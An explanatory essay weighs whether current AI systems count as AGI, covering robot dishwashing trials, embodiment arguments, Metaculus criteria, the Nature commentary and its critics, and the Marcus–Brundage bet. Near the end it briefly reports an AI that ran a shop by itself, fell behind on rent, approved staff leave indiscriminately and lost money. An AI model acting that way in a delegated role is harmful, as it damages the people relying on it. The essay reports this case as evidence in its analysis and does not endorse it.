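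The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that Figure did not publish an error rate or the number of attempts behind the video. The dishes are plastic, and it is unclear how the robot would perform in another kitchen. Rivière and Denain add that the robot had handled only larger items, not forks or knives. They estimate that it is roughly 40 percent slower than a person, which is fast for a robot.

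Physical Intelligence has come closer to actual dishwashing. It filmed a robot doing the hardest of Holson's wet tasks, which IEEE Spectrum describes as washing the grease off a pan in a sink with a sponge. Across all the tasks the company attempted, its robots succeeded 52 percent of the time and got 72 percent of the way through on average. If a success counts as 100 percent, the failed attempts got a little over 40 percent of the way on average. The company calls the results inconsistent and says it didn't do everything it could to raise the success rate. Rivière and Denain report that it claims its robots have cleaned some counters in homes that were not in the training data, but that it doesn't claim this for the pan.

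Academic papers report more modest results, usually with numbers. *Kitchen Robotic Manipulation utilizing Foundation Models* reports 259 successes in 296 attempts at picking up dishes or stacking cups. The robot picked up dishes about 90 percent of the time in each of two kitchens. It also moved dishes from the sink to a dishwasher, but only in a demonstration with no reported success rate.

*ZimaBlue* (2026) reports results for a model, trained partly on video, that attempted each of 50 simulated kitchen tasks 50 times. The model scrubbed a cutting board in 90 percent of attempts, loaded a dishwasher in 54 percent, prepared coffee in 22 percent and packed identical lunches in 6 percent. It had practiced these kinds of tasks. It did better on single movements, such as closing a fridge or turning on a tap, with an average success rate of 78 percent. A longer chore combines several of these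 movements, so one failure can spoil it.

BEHAVIOR, a benchmark from Stanford University, covers longer household chores in simulated homes. Its first public challenge, in 2025, had 50 chores. The winning team earned about 26 percent of the available points, even with credit for partly finished chores. That result is a year old, and newer models may well do better.

| Robot or model | Task | Result | New kitchen? | Who measured it |
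|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure's Helix 02 | Unload and reload a dishwasher | One four-minute video, no success rate | Not shown | The company |
| Physical Intelligence | Wash a greasy pan, among other tasks | 52% average over all the tasks | Not claimed for the pan | The company |
| *Kitchen Robotic Manipulation* | Pick up dishes from a sink | About 90% | Two kitchens | Its developers |
| *ZimaBlue* | Load a simulated dishwasher | 54% | Simulated | Its developers |

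None of these is the figure a judge would most want, an independently measured success rate for washing dishes in kitchens the robot had not seen.

Outsiders who look closely at cleaning robots often find people doing some of the work. In October 2026, a MarketWatch reporter had a humanoid made by the company Tau clean an apartment. MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026) explains that workers at Tau's headquarters operated the robot by remote control, watching through its cameras. Tau is open about this. It charges a low price because it wants the recordings, as there is no existing archive from which a machine could learn how best to grip a cup. Rivière and Denain mention that Loki Robotics' cleaning robots worked eight-hour shifts in offices and on campuses but needed remote help in many unusual situations.

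Companies have begun marketing chore robots to households. Digital Trends' *Flourish 1 promises to learn household chores in 30 minutes* describes a $3,555 robot that went on preorder at the end of September. Its maker says an owner can spend half an hour teaching it to load a dishwasher, but the announcement doesn't establish which dishes it can handle safely or how often a person has to step in.

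Robots do much better when the job hardly varies. Rivière and Denain report that a model from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4 percent success rate and no human help. In April another company, Generalist, announced what it called "production-level success rates" across a broad range of physical skills. Ars Technica put the figure at 99 percent in the headline of *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026). Washing dishes at home is harder because no two sinks of dirty dishes are the same. Rivière and Denain name a nearly full dishwasher and dried food as variations that nobody had tested.

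By late 2026 the best robots could do parts of the washing-up, often slowly, but nobody had shown that any of them could do the whole job reliably in an unfamiliar kitchen. The file-exploring agent can't do any of it, because it has no arm and its model has learned to produce text rather than movements.

### Why physical skill might be required

The simplest argument for including dishwashing is that people can do it, so an AI with the breadth of human ability should be able to as well. Defining AGI as AI that can do any task a human can do already includes it. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, also counts physical skills in its framework for comparing AI with humans. Manipulation and robotic intelligence are two of the framework's nine domains, alongside others such as language, creativity and social interaction. However, the framework covers AI and robots in general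 and does not set a threshold for AGI.

The best-known physical tests are more about unfamiliar surroundings than strength or dexterity. Steve Wozniak's coffee test is hard because the machine has to work out where a stranger keeps the coffee and how their coffee maker works. It would be easy in a kitchen the machine knew, since vending machines already make coffee. The test is similar to the job in the shop's folder, with the added difficulty of pouring water.

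In 2022 Gary Marcus proposed a harder test, working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. It was one of the things he offered to bet Elon Musk that AI would be unable to do by 2029. Cooking is much further off than dishwashing. Rivière and Denain put cooking simple meals in their lowest category, "Early research stage". No general-purpose robot had made pasta or a salad, and in one of the better demonstrations people had already peeled and cut the ingredients.

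But a system without a body could win Marcus's bet, because an AI had to manage only three of the five tasks. Besides cooking, these were following a film, following a novel, writing more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs, and turning mathematicians' proofs into a form that a computer can check. Marcus was therefore treating cooking as good evidence of generality, not as a necessary part of it. This fits with *A Definition of AGI*, which he later signed and which leaves out motor skills.

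Yann LeCun also often points out that a ten-year-old can clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher the first time someone asks, whereas no robot can. His complaint is mainly about how machines learn. The child doesn't need thousands of demonstrations, because she already has a good idea of what will happen if she tilts a full glass. LeCun's world models are meant to give AI the same kind of foresight.

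His example makes the child's task look a bit too easy, since she has spent ten years picking things up and dropping them. A fairer comparison would be with a robot model that has also had a lot of general practice, such as Physical Intelligence's. That model still needed hours of new data for each task and then failed about half the time. So there is still a gap between the child and the robot, though it is smaller than "the first time someone asks" suggests.

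A deeper argument is that nobody can understand the world without acting in it. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces this idea in AI research to the roboticist Rodney Brooks. In 1986 he claimed that intelligence is situated in the world, "not in theorems," and that intelligent behavior develops through an agent's interaction with its surroundings. He was opposing Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's 1976 hypothesis that a physical system for manipulating symbols has everything general intelligent action requires.

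The file-exploring agent is an awkward case for both sides. It works through symbols, like Newell and Simon's systems, but it also acts in its surroundings, which are files, and corrects itself when the results are wrong, as Brooks wanted. If interaction is what matters, a defender of Brooks would have to explain why interacting with a kitchen counts for more than interacting with a folder.

One possible explanation is that words about physical things get their meaning from handling those things. The agent could explain why a soapy glass slips, and even write out the formula for holding it, without being able to hold one. A critic would say it has learned only what people say about glasses. But most people have never handled uranium or flown a plane, and nobody concludes that they can't understand anything about either. Acting in the world is clearly a good way to gain understanding, but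 it is much less certain that it's the only way. Failing to wash dishes doesn't settle the question, because the agent might understand dishes and lack only the skill to wash them.

### Whether a person who cannot move is a good comparison

Several definitions deliberately leave out physical skill. Morris and colleagues say it makes a system more general, but they don't require it for any of their levels. In a Nature commentary, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that current AI is already generally intelligent, and they reply directly to the objection that intelligence needs a body.

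Chen and colleagues, quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reply that demanding a body is a human-centered bias that people seem to apply only to AI. They argue that we would call an alien intelligent even if it had no body and talked to us by radio, and that we would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat. The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and his physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. Chen and colleagues conclude that "motor capabilities are separable from general intelligence."

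Two readers raise good objections in the comments at Daily Nous. Daniel Story notes that Chen and colleagues begin by defining general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. That standard is based on humans, so it is odd for them to call a critic's standard biased for being based on humans. If controlling one's movements is partly a cognitive task, the alien may be intelligent but lack an ability the definition covers. Will Conner objects that Chen and colleagues switch between "intelligence" and "general intelligence", and that Hawking, unlike a brain in a vat, had a body.

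Conner also suggests that the best reason for requiring embodiment is that an intelligent system has to receive feedback from its environment and adapt to it, a reason that has nothing to do with human bodies. This makes the requirement more plausible, but also easier to meet. The file-exploring agent adapted to feedback at almost every step.

The comparison with Hawking is also weak because he lost the use of a skill that the agent has never had. Before motor neuron disease destroyed the nerve cells that carried commands to his muscles, he had walked, written by hand and steered a rowing crew at Oxford. If a doctor could have repaired those nerves, he would presumably have been able to wash a dish. The file-exploring agent wouldn't know how to close a hand around a plate even if it had a perfect robot body.

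Brain implants illustrate the difference. In 2012 the BrainGate research group reported on a woman who had been unable to move her arms or legs for almost 15 years after a stroke. Using an implant that picked up signals from her brain, she directed a robot arm to bring her a bottle of coffee and drank from it. She had kept enough of the ability to control an arm to use one when the researchers supplied it.

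The other examples have a similar problem. Chen and colleagues also imagine something that answers any question accurately but never moves. Someone could connect it to a robot and keep asking what the motors should do next. If the answers came quickly enough, the robot would wash the dishes. The imaginary being therefore has the ability that critics say AI lacks, so it can't show that the ability is unnecessary for general intelligence.

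A better example is someone who has been paralyzed from birth. This person has never learned to control a working body and might find it very hard to learn as an adult, but we would still say they have general intelligence. So a general mind doesn't have to be able to wash dishes, or even to have learned to control a hand. This is a sound argument against making physical skill a strict requirement for intelligence.

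Physical skill can still matter to a claim of AGI. We are confident that a paralyzed person is intelligent because of everything else they can do, such as learning from experience and coping with new situations. An AI would need equally good evidence. A company that says its AI has the full breadth of human ability is also claiming more than that the AI has a mind. A customer who bought it to run a restaurant could fairly complain if it couldn't wash dishes, even if it was intelligent.

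### Giving the agent a robot

A middle position, between requiring physical skill and ignoring it, is that an AGI doesn't need a body but should be able to learn to operate a robot that someone gives it, as a person can learn to drive a forklift. The agent would lose marks only if it couldn't learn to do this.

The work by Tau's remote operators makes this view more reasonable than it might sound. If a person can do a chore by operating a robot remotely through its cameras, the robot's body is good enough for that chore. A judge can then give the AI the same robot and cameras and see how far it falls short, knowing that the hardware isn't the reason.

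Butter-Bench, published by Andon Labs in October 2025, comes close to this test. A language model directs a robot vacuum cleaner through simple commands, such as driving to a place or taking a picture, and has to deliver butter to someone in an office. It must work out which package is likely to contain the butter and wait until the person has taken it. People averaged 95 percent on these tasks, while the best model averaged 40 percent. Models had particular trouble with planning routes and with the social parts of the job. The robot had no hands, so a lack of dexterity doesn't explain the models' failures. The later models that learned ARC-AGI-3's games might do much better.

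The result of a test like this depends on the commands the robot accepts. For example, Figure says its robot's software has three layers. The top layer interprets language and the scene and sets goals, such as carrying the bowls to the counter. The middle layer turns these goals into positions for every joint 200 times a second. The bottom layer handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second. A language model that takes a few seconds to reply could replace only the top layer.

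If the file-exploring agent filled that place, it could tell the robot to pick up the cups, and Figure's other two layers would carry out the instruction. The dishes would get washed, or at least loaded. This is practical, and companies are already moving toward it. Rivière and Denain report that Figure has connected OpenAI's models to its robots and that Musk expects Grok to direct Tesla's humanoids. Goldfeder and colleagues would presumably accept the arrangement, since they allow an intelligence to consist of coordinated specialists. But the agent would deserve credit only for organizing the work, because the result wouldn't show that it had learned to do the dishes itself, only that the combined product can do them.

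A stricter judge would want to see the agent acquire the skill. Physical Intelligence trained two models on the same new tasks. One had already received the company's general training on robot data, and it succeeded 52 percent of the time. The other was an ordinary model that can process images and text but lacked that training. It did not succeed at any of the tasks and got 9 percent of the way on average. General knowledge from pictures and text apparently did little to prepare it for controlling a robot.

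This counts against the idea that a model which is good with text could learn to wash dishes in an afternoon. It is weaker evidence about an agent, because an agent can write programs. A very capable one might build a simulated kitchen, train a separate control network in it and load that network onto the robot. Figure trained its own bottom layer entirely in simulation, and this layer replaced more than 109,000 lines of hand-written code. An agent that did all this by itself would have learned to wash dishes by doing a robotics engineer's job. A judge who cares about results should accept that, although the agent would probably need many trials with real plates before its network worked at the sink.

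Testers could find out with a fairly simple experiment:

1. Give the agent and some volunteers, none of whom has operated a robot before, the same two-armed robot, with the same cameras and instructions.
2. Provide controls for moving the arms and hands, but no ready-made command for picking up a plate.
3. Allow everyone 20 hours of practice in one kitchen. The agent may write programs or train a network during this time.
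4. Move the robot to a kitchen that is new to everyone and have each of them wash the same mixture of dishes.
5. Count how many dishes come out clean and unbroken, and how long it takes.

If the volunteers wash 80 percent of the dishes successfully and the agent washes 10 percent, the agent has failed to learn something that ordinary people learned with the same body. If it washes 70 percent, a critic could hardly still say that it lacks the capacity for physical work. The volunteers have an advantage because they have used their own hands all their lives. Even a person who has never washed a plate knows how a plate behaves, and supporters of the middle view want an AGI to have that knowledge too.

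### Metaculus' two questions about AGI

The forecasting site Metaculus runs two popular questions about when AGI will arrive. In late October 2026, the median forecast was September 3, 2027, for the first "weakly general" AI and November 8, 2030, for the first general AI. Only the second question involves a robot, so the physical requirement seems to add a little over three years to the forecast.

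The two sets of criteria differ in several other ways, however. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* gives the criteria for the weaker question, under an older title. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction-market copy of the stronger question, gives the criteria for the stronger one.

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
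|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass as human in a Turing test of the kind that would have won a silver Loebner Prize, a former contest for chatbots | Pass as human for two hours, with text, images and audio, against judges who are trying to expose it |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Score 90% on sentences where common sense shows what a pronoun refers to, and beat three-quarters of students on SAT mathematics | Average 90% on questions from many fields of expertise |
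| Games or programming | Learn to explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge in under 100 hours of play | Solve 90% of interview-level programming problems with its first answer |
| Physical skill | None | Assemble a detailed model car with a robot |
| Who can do these things | A typical college-educated person, easily | At least some people |
| Median forecast | September 3, 2027 | November 8, 2030 |
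| Range given | September 2026 to November 2029 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

The three-year gap therefore reflects the harder conversation as well as the robot. A system that already knew how to build the car could easily still fail a two-hour interrogation by hostile judges. The two dates don't show how much of the delay forecasters attribute to the robot. To measure that, Metaculus would need a third question with the same criteria as the stronger one but without the car.

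The pass mark for the expert questions also varies between copies. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, which preserves Metaculus' own wording from March 2026, requires only a 90 percent average, while the Manifold version adds a minimum of 75 percent in every field.

The robot requirement is close to the middle view. The question is about a "unified software system" that doesn't need a body of its own but must assemble the car from ordinary written instructions "when equipped with appropriate actuators", meaning motors and grippers. A company couldn't meet the criteria by joining several unrelated specialized systems together, because the same system must be able to report on its progress and identify objects while it works.

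In other ways the car is an easier test than a stranger's kitchen. The kit comes with instructions, nothing is wet, and one successful demonstration is enough, so a system could fail 99 times and still qualify. But assembling the car requires precise work with small parts, which robots are bad at. Rivière and Denain put assembling IKEA furniture in their lowest category. In the closest attempt they found, a robot held planks in place while a person put in all the screws. A one-eighth-scale model car has much smaller parts than a bookshelf.

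Forecasters nevertheless expect quick progress. In March 2026, their median date for the stronger question was September 2032, according to the copy at Longterm Wiki. That is almost two years earlier than the median from about seven months before.

The file-exploring agent would meet neither set of criteria. It fails the stronger set on the car task, among other things. It also fails the weaker set, which requires no robot, because its model can't process images of the exam pages or the video game's screen. A version that could process images might pass the weaker test and so count as the first artificial general intelligence under the question's older wording.

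## Judging from a broad record of results

Because the file-exploring agent passes some tests and fails others, some researchers think it is a mistake to look for one correct test. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh says the "G" in AGI probably means there will never be a single correct test. An alternative is to look at everything a system has done and ask what would explain it. If it writes good essays, proves theorems and repairs programs, the simplest explanation may be that it is generally intelligent.

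### The argument in Nature

The best-known recent version comes from Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, the Nature commentary that mentions Stephen Hawking in its reply about bodies. Its argument has five steps:

1. General intelligence is the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. It takes breadth, meaning ability in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in them. Clear cases show roughly how much is enough, since people have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't.
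2. A system can have it without being perfect, mastering every task, thinking the way people do or surpassing them.
3. We credit other people with intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. We should judge machines in the same way.
4. The best language models do well enough in enough domains.
5. So if individual people have general intelligence, these models have it too.

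Some, including Goldfeder and colleagues, hold that people aren't general either. Chen and colleagues consider this view coherent but set it aside as too far removed from most discussion of AI.

For the fourth step they use three levels of evidence, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for the University of California:

| Level | What counts as evidence | Have the best models reached it? |
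|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Not needed, since few people reach it |

At the first level, another group in San Diego found in March 2025 that judges in a Turing test picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time, much more often than they picked the real person.

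The second step removes some unreasonable demands, such as mastering every profession, which no individual can do. But failing at something few people can do is different from failing at something nearly everyone can do. Chen and colleagues also point out that people can't control eight arms independently, as an octopus can. This shows that an intelligent being can lack some abilities, but their definition is about human tasks, which include remembering what happened yesterday.

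The definition also requires an AI to be capable of almost all human cognitive tasks, while the evidence covers only a selection of impressive ones. When a person can do those, we can usually infer that they can do the others, but GPT-5's jagged profile is a reason not to infer this about machines. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* notes that the abilities of AI systems don't occur in the same combinations as ours. An extreme example is a program of about 960 lines that Sanghi and Dowe wrote in 2003, which beat the average human score on some IQ tests but could do nothing else.

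Language models can do far more than that program, so the bundling problem doesn't refute the argument. But it does mean the list of successes has to be much longer and more varied for a machine than for a person, and should include ordinary tasks as well as difficult ones.

### Replies to the main objections

Critics usually complain first that language models make things up. Chen and colleagues reply that people also have false memories and biases, and often assert them confidently. In the comments at Daily Nous, the philosopher Elisa Freschi objects that the machines' mistakes can be completely unlike ours. Another reader adds that a philosophy professor can say roughly where her knowledge runs out, while a model's errors are unpredictable. Predictability seems to matter more than who makes more mistakes. A shop owner can more easily work with a bookkeeper who is often wrong about tax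 law and admits it than with an agent that could be wrong about anything.

Another objection is that models need vast amounts of text, whereas children learn from a few examples. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level and one who took a single year are equally good at chess. That is a good answer if the question is how well someone plays. But if both took up an unfamiliar game, the faster learner would probably be better at it for a long time, and definitions like Chollet's equate intelligence with the speed of learning.

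Critics also say that language models have no model of the world. Chen and colleagues answer that having one only requires predicting what would happen if things were different. The file-exploring agent meets this standard, at least within the folder. It could predict what the sales report would have shown if September's refunds had been labeled like July's, and run the program to check.

On autonomy, they accept that even coding agents typically act only when a user gives them a task, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, who could be intelligent even though she answered only when asked. Will Conner, at Daily Nous, considers this argument far too quick. He finds it plausible that general intelligence includes forming new goals in new situations and adapting how one pursues them, and notes that some experts hold this view. The file-exploring agent formed smaller goals, such as adding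 up the refunds, but the owner provided the main one.

The oracle example works better as an argument about intelligence than about AGI, because OpenAI's charter requires "highly autonomous systems" and an oracle is not one. *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosophical response to the commentary, objects that the commentary's argument slips from general intelligence to the term AGI. It is right to separate the two, because many definitions of AGI include something besides intelligence. Chen and colleagues say that companies' demands for profitability and perfect reliability distort the question. Those demands are poor measures of intelligence, but they may be what a contract or a customer requires.

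### Earlier arguments that generality had arrived

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made this argument before the Nature commentary, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023). They compared the language models of the time with ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but people now recognize it as the first general-purpose electronic computer because it could be programmed to do many kinds of calculation. They thought people would eventually see early language models the same way.

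They described five kinds of generality. The models covered any topic people had written about online, and performed many tasks, such as summarizing, translating and explaining. Some handled images and sound as well as text. They conversed in dozens of languages. They could also take on a new task from a description or a few examples, with no further training. One test was to ask for "equiantonyms", a made-up term for pairs of opposites with the same number of letters. A model that produced some had done a task its designers had probably never thought of.

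This last ability matters most to their argument, because developers of narrow systems have to choose the tasks in advance. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claimed that the models were competent at nearly any information task that people can do, if someone can state it in words and measure the result. That covers a great deal of office work but not physical chores such as washing dishes. Calling the models "competent" was also generous in 2023, because they made simple arithmetic mistakes and invented court cases, as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig admitted.

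They gave four reasons why people resisted the conclusion: doubts about the tests, loyalty to other theories of AI, a wish to see humans as special, and worry about the economy. Only the first is an objection to the evidence, and they thought it had some merit. We assume that a person who passes a law exam can handle related questions, but we can't assume the same of a model, because its developers may have tuned it to the exam.

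The novelist Robin Sloan (2026), in *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*, makes a simpler argument from history. Developers trained each earlier landmark system for one purpose. AlphaGo only played Go, and AlphaFold only predicted the shapes of proteins. Language models were also trained for one purpose, predicting text, but they turned out to be useful for a huge range of other things. Sloan thinks "general" is the important word in "artificial general intelligence", and that on a plain reading the models are general.

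Sloan is right about the change, but a comparison with AlphaGo can show only that language models are broader than AlphaGo, not that they are as broad as people. According to hpc.social's *Robin Sloan- AGI is already here!*, he dates the arrival of AGI to GPT-3, a 2020 model that often struggled to stay coherent within a paragraph. If GPT-3 qualifies, AGI requires breadth but very little skill, and Brockman's "AGI era" began six years before he announced it.

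In late February 2026, a user of AI coding tools made a more personal case in *AGI is Here*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post has four criteria: an AI must be able to think, including reasoning in new ways; plan; achieve goals, including ones it sets along the way; and be flexible enough to "meaningfully attempt" most human tasks. The writer found it hard to deny that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 met the first three. He was less sure of the fourth, because they couldn't make a peanut butter sandwich, but he blamed the harness more than the models. He called the result "minimum viable AGI", meaning AI just general enough to deserve the label.

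A reader objected that the post gave no examples for the first three criteria, and suspected that it amounted to being very impressed. The objection is fair, although weeks of daily use do reveal things that a short test misses. The word "attempt" is a bigger weakness because it includes complete failures. A robot that breaks every plate has attempted to wash up, and a model that writes a confident but useless legal brief has perhaps attempted legal work.

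### Whether behavior is enough

All these arguments infer intelligence from behavior. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) argues that no amount of behavior could justify the inference. He also objects that defining intelligence by "cognitive" tasks is circular if those are tasks that need intelligence. And if the definition covers imitations as well as real intelligence, he argues, it can't be used to tell them apart, just as a miner can't prove he has found gold by defining gold as a yellow metal.

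Feser holds that intelligence is the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. Mathematics and science are results of that ability. In his view, a computer responds only to the physical form of symbols, not their meaning, so it can only simulate intelligence. He compares it to a stage magician. However good the trick is, we know it isn't magic because we know what kind of methods magicians use.

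Feser's comparison with sleight of hand assumes that computers can't be intelligent, which he would have to prove. We know that sleight of hand isn't magic because magic would have to break the laws of nature, but no widely accepted account of intelligence rules out computers in a similar way. Brain cells also respond to electrical and chemical signals and not to what they mean, yet people understand things. Feser can answer that the human intellect isn't purely material, as he argues elsewhere, but readers who don't share that view have little reason to accept the comparison.

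Tim Maudlin, another philosopher, raises a more practical problem at Daily Nous. In principle, a big enough look-up table could hold a good reply to every possible typed conversation. It would pass the Turing test, but nobody would call it intelligent. For conversations of 1,000 characters, using 30 different characters, the table would have to cover about 10^1,477 possibilities, while the observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms. Maudlin replies that the size doesn't matter, because the table still shows that a system can behave intelligently without being intelligent.

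Maudlin is right that behavior can't prove intelligence. But a judge looking for the best explanation of a record doesn't need proof, and can dismiss a lookup table that could never exist. His other point is harder to dismiss. We draw conclusions from a person's exam result partly because we know how people normally produce their answers, and we would conclude something different if we learned that the candidate had a phone. A language model's training is a bit like that phone. The third step of the Nature argument is that people and machines should be held to the same standard, and that standard should include how they got their answers.

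Most definitions of AGI can be applied without settling Feser's question of whether computers have intelligence or only simulate it. Readers of his essay ask whether only simulating intelligence would prevent a computer from ever doing certain things. If it wouldn't, an AI could replace every bookkeeper without understanding invoices, and it would still meet a definition based on work.

### Benchmark results and flexible competence

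In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a direct reply to the Nature commentary, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that benchmarks measure narrow skills under controlled conditions, and that a system can do well on them without being able to cope with novelty, uncertainty or changing aims. Companies can also train models on the benchmarks or on very similar material. Even a Turing test can be passed with tricks, as the chatbot Eugene Goostman reportedly did by exploiting superficial conversational cues and the gullibility of non-expert judges.

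Their example from psychology is a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them. The pigeons could do this with new photographs, so they had not just memorized the set. But nobody concludes that a pigeon understands what a person is. Two animals, or an animal and a machine, can give the same answers for different reasons, and the difference may show up only when the task changes.

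Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe a study of this kind by Loru and others, who asked people and language models to rate how reliable news sources were. The people's and models' final ratings often agreed, but comparing only those ratings would have missed a difference in how they handled thin or conflicting evidence. People tended to hold back or say they were unsure, while the models gave confident ratings even when the material was explicitly uncertain.

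Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate that AI automation would raise productivity by at most 0.66 percent over ten years, and a report that only a minority of companies earn meaningful returns from it. A productivity forecast depends on prices and on how quickly companies change, so it is a poor measure of what a model can do.

### Evidence that would separate the two sides

Both sides expect a capable model to pass many familiar tests. One side thinks that it passes because it is flexible, and the other that it has practiced on very similar material. So a judge needs tests on which the two explanations predict different results. Suppose the chances of a pass are as follows:

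| | If the model is flexible | If it relies on similar practice | How far one pass favors flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar kind of test | 90% | 80% | 1.125 to 1 |
| A version changed in an unexpected way | 80% | 20% | 4 to 1 |

These numbers are invented for illustration. If the results are independent, the ratios can be multiplied, so ten passes on familiar tests favor flexibility by only about 3.2 to 1, while two passes on changed tests favor it by 16 to 1. The familiar tests may be even weaker evidence, because a company that trained its model on material like one of them has probably done the same for the others. A long list of successes is therefore weaker evidence than it looks if practice would explain every item on it.

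The clearest case of practice is contamination, where the test questions or close copies of them are in the training data. To prevent this, *How to test for artificial general intelligence*, an article from early 2026, proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" in which a judge can design any task, and neither the AI nor the human taking the test knows the task in advance.

Testers can also remove information from a question. According to Quattrociocchi and colleagues, studies of medical questions found that models stayed accurate even when key inputs were missing. If a model correctly answers a question about an X-ray without the X-ray, it must be getting the answer from somewhere else, such as the wording. The same models became unstable after small changes to the questions.

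The handmade harness for one ARC-AGI-3 game, which was useless on an unfamiliar game, is a poor test of this kind because its failure shows how poorly help prepared for one game can transfer to another, not how flexible the model is by itself. A fair experiment would give both people and models the original and changed tasks, because the change may make the task harder for everyone. If people fall from 80 to 70 percent and a model falls from 90 to 50, only about 30 of the model's 40 lost points need an explanation other than added difficulty.

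Unusual failures are useful evidence too. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, describes a small San Francisco shop that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in four months. Plenty of new shops lose money under human managers, so the loss alone proves little. The leave approvals are stronger evidence, because a person who can run a shop's accounts normally also realizes that someone has to be there to open it. But this is one anecdote, and the same AI might do much better after a single reminder.

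### Results from different models

When GPT-6 Astra came out, the AGI Society, which runs the AGI conferences, compared the model's published results with the tests that researchers had proposed over the years. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found many results for mathematics, programming, computer use and professional work, but no direct result for some of the other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. It could list only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers can't explain from its design.

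The older proposals also include the coffee test and an employment test by the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, in which machines do the jobs that people do for pay. The coffee test involves making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, which takes a robot, so no score from a model alone could count as a result. A missing result isn't a failure, but companies choose many of the test results they publish, so a judge shouldn't assume that a model would do as well on tests with no published results.

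Results from other models can't fill the gaps, as AGI Society explains. Within days of the claims about Astra, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra put it into a form that a computer could check. The proof, which still needed independent scrutiny, may show what OpenAI can build, but it isn't evidence that Astra could have found it.

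Suppose five models take ten tests and each passes a different two. Their pooled record is perfect, but no model has passed more than two tests. Adding results from AlphaFold and a driverless car would broaden the record without making any system general. The Nature argument has the same weakness because it is about "current LLMs" as a group. GPT-4.5 did well in the Turing test, while other models won the olympiad medals. The best models of late 2026 could very likely do both, but showing this would require testing a single model on both.

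Scores for a single model can be hard to combine too, as Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3 showed. On OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI reports 72.6 percent for Astra, but Snorkel AI's listing ranked Claude Opus 5 first with 44.33 percent. Either the two companies scored the test differently or Astra wasn't in the listing. A judge should find out which before comparing the two numbers.

### The Marcus–Brundage tasks

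A fixed list of varied tasks, agreed in advance, avoids some of these problems. At the end of 2024 Gary Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and was much more optimistic about AI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed on ten tasks:

1. Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists, and summarize it accurately.
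2. Do much the same with a new novel.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without making things up.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
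8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, again nearly alone.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, again nearly alone.
10. Turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can verify.

If a panel of judges finds that AI could do eight of these by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to one Marcus chooses. At those odds, the bet is worth making for Brundage only if he thinks he has more than about a 91 percent chance of winning. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17 percent chance.

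A reader of Marcus and Brundage complained that tasks 7, 8 and 9 verge on superintelligence because so few people can do them. This is partly right. An AI may miss only two of the ten tasks, so even a system that did the seven others would need one of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel, and hardly anyone alive could pass. However, Marcus and Brundage never said that AGI required all ten tasks. They took them from two of Marcus's lists, one for AGI and one for matching leading humans. According to AGI Society, eight successes would be strong evidence for the "G", which leaves open whether a system with fewer could also be general.

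The bet also refers to "AI systems" in the plural. If that allows a different system for each task, Brundage could win with eight specialized systems, none of which would have to be general. Marcus applied a stricter standard in *2025 in AI predictions*, where he forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks that year.

Accounts of Astra's performance conflict. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) reports that Marcus thought Astra met only one or two of his ten points. But gleem, posting in the Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, quotes him as saying that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of them. Both may reflect his view, since a model can seem good enough at writing obituaries before anyone has tested it properly. The panel will have to decide what "reliably" means for 10,000 lines of code and how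 to judge whether a screenplay deserves an Oscar.

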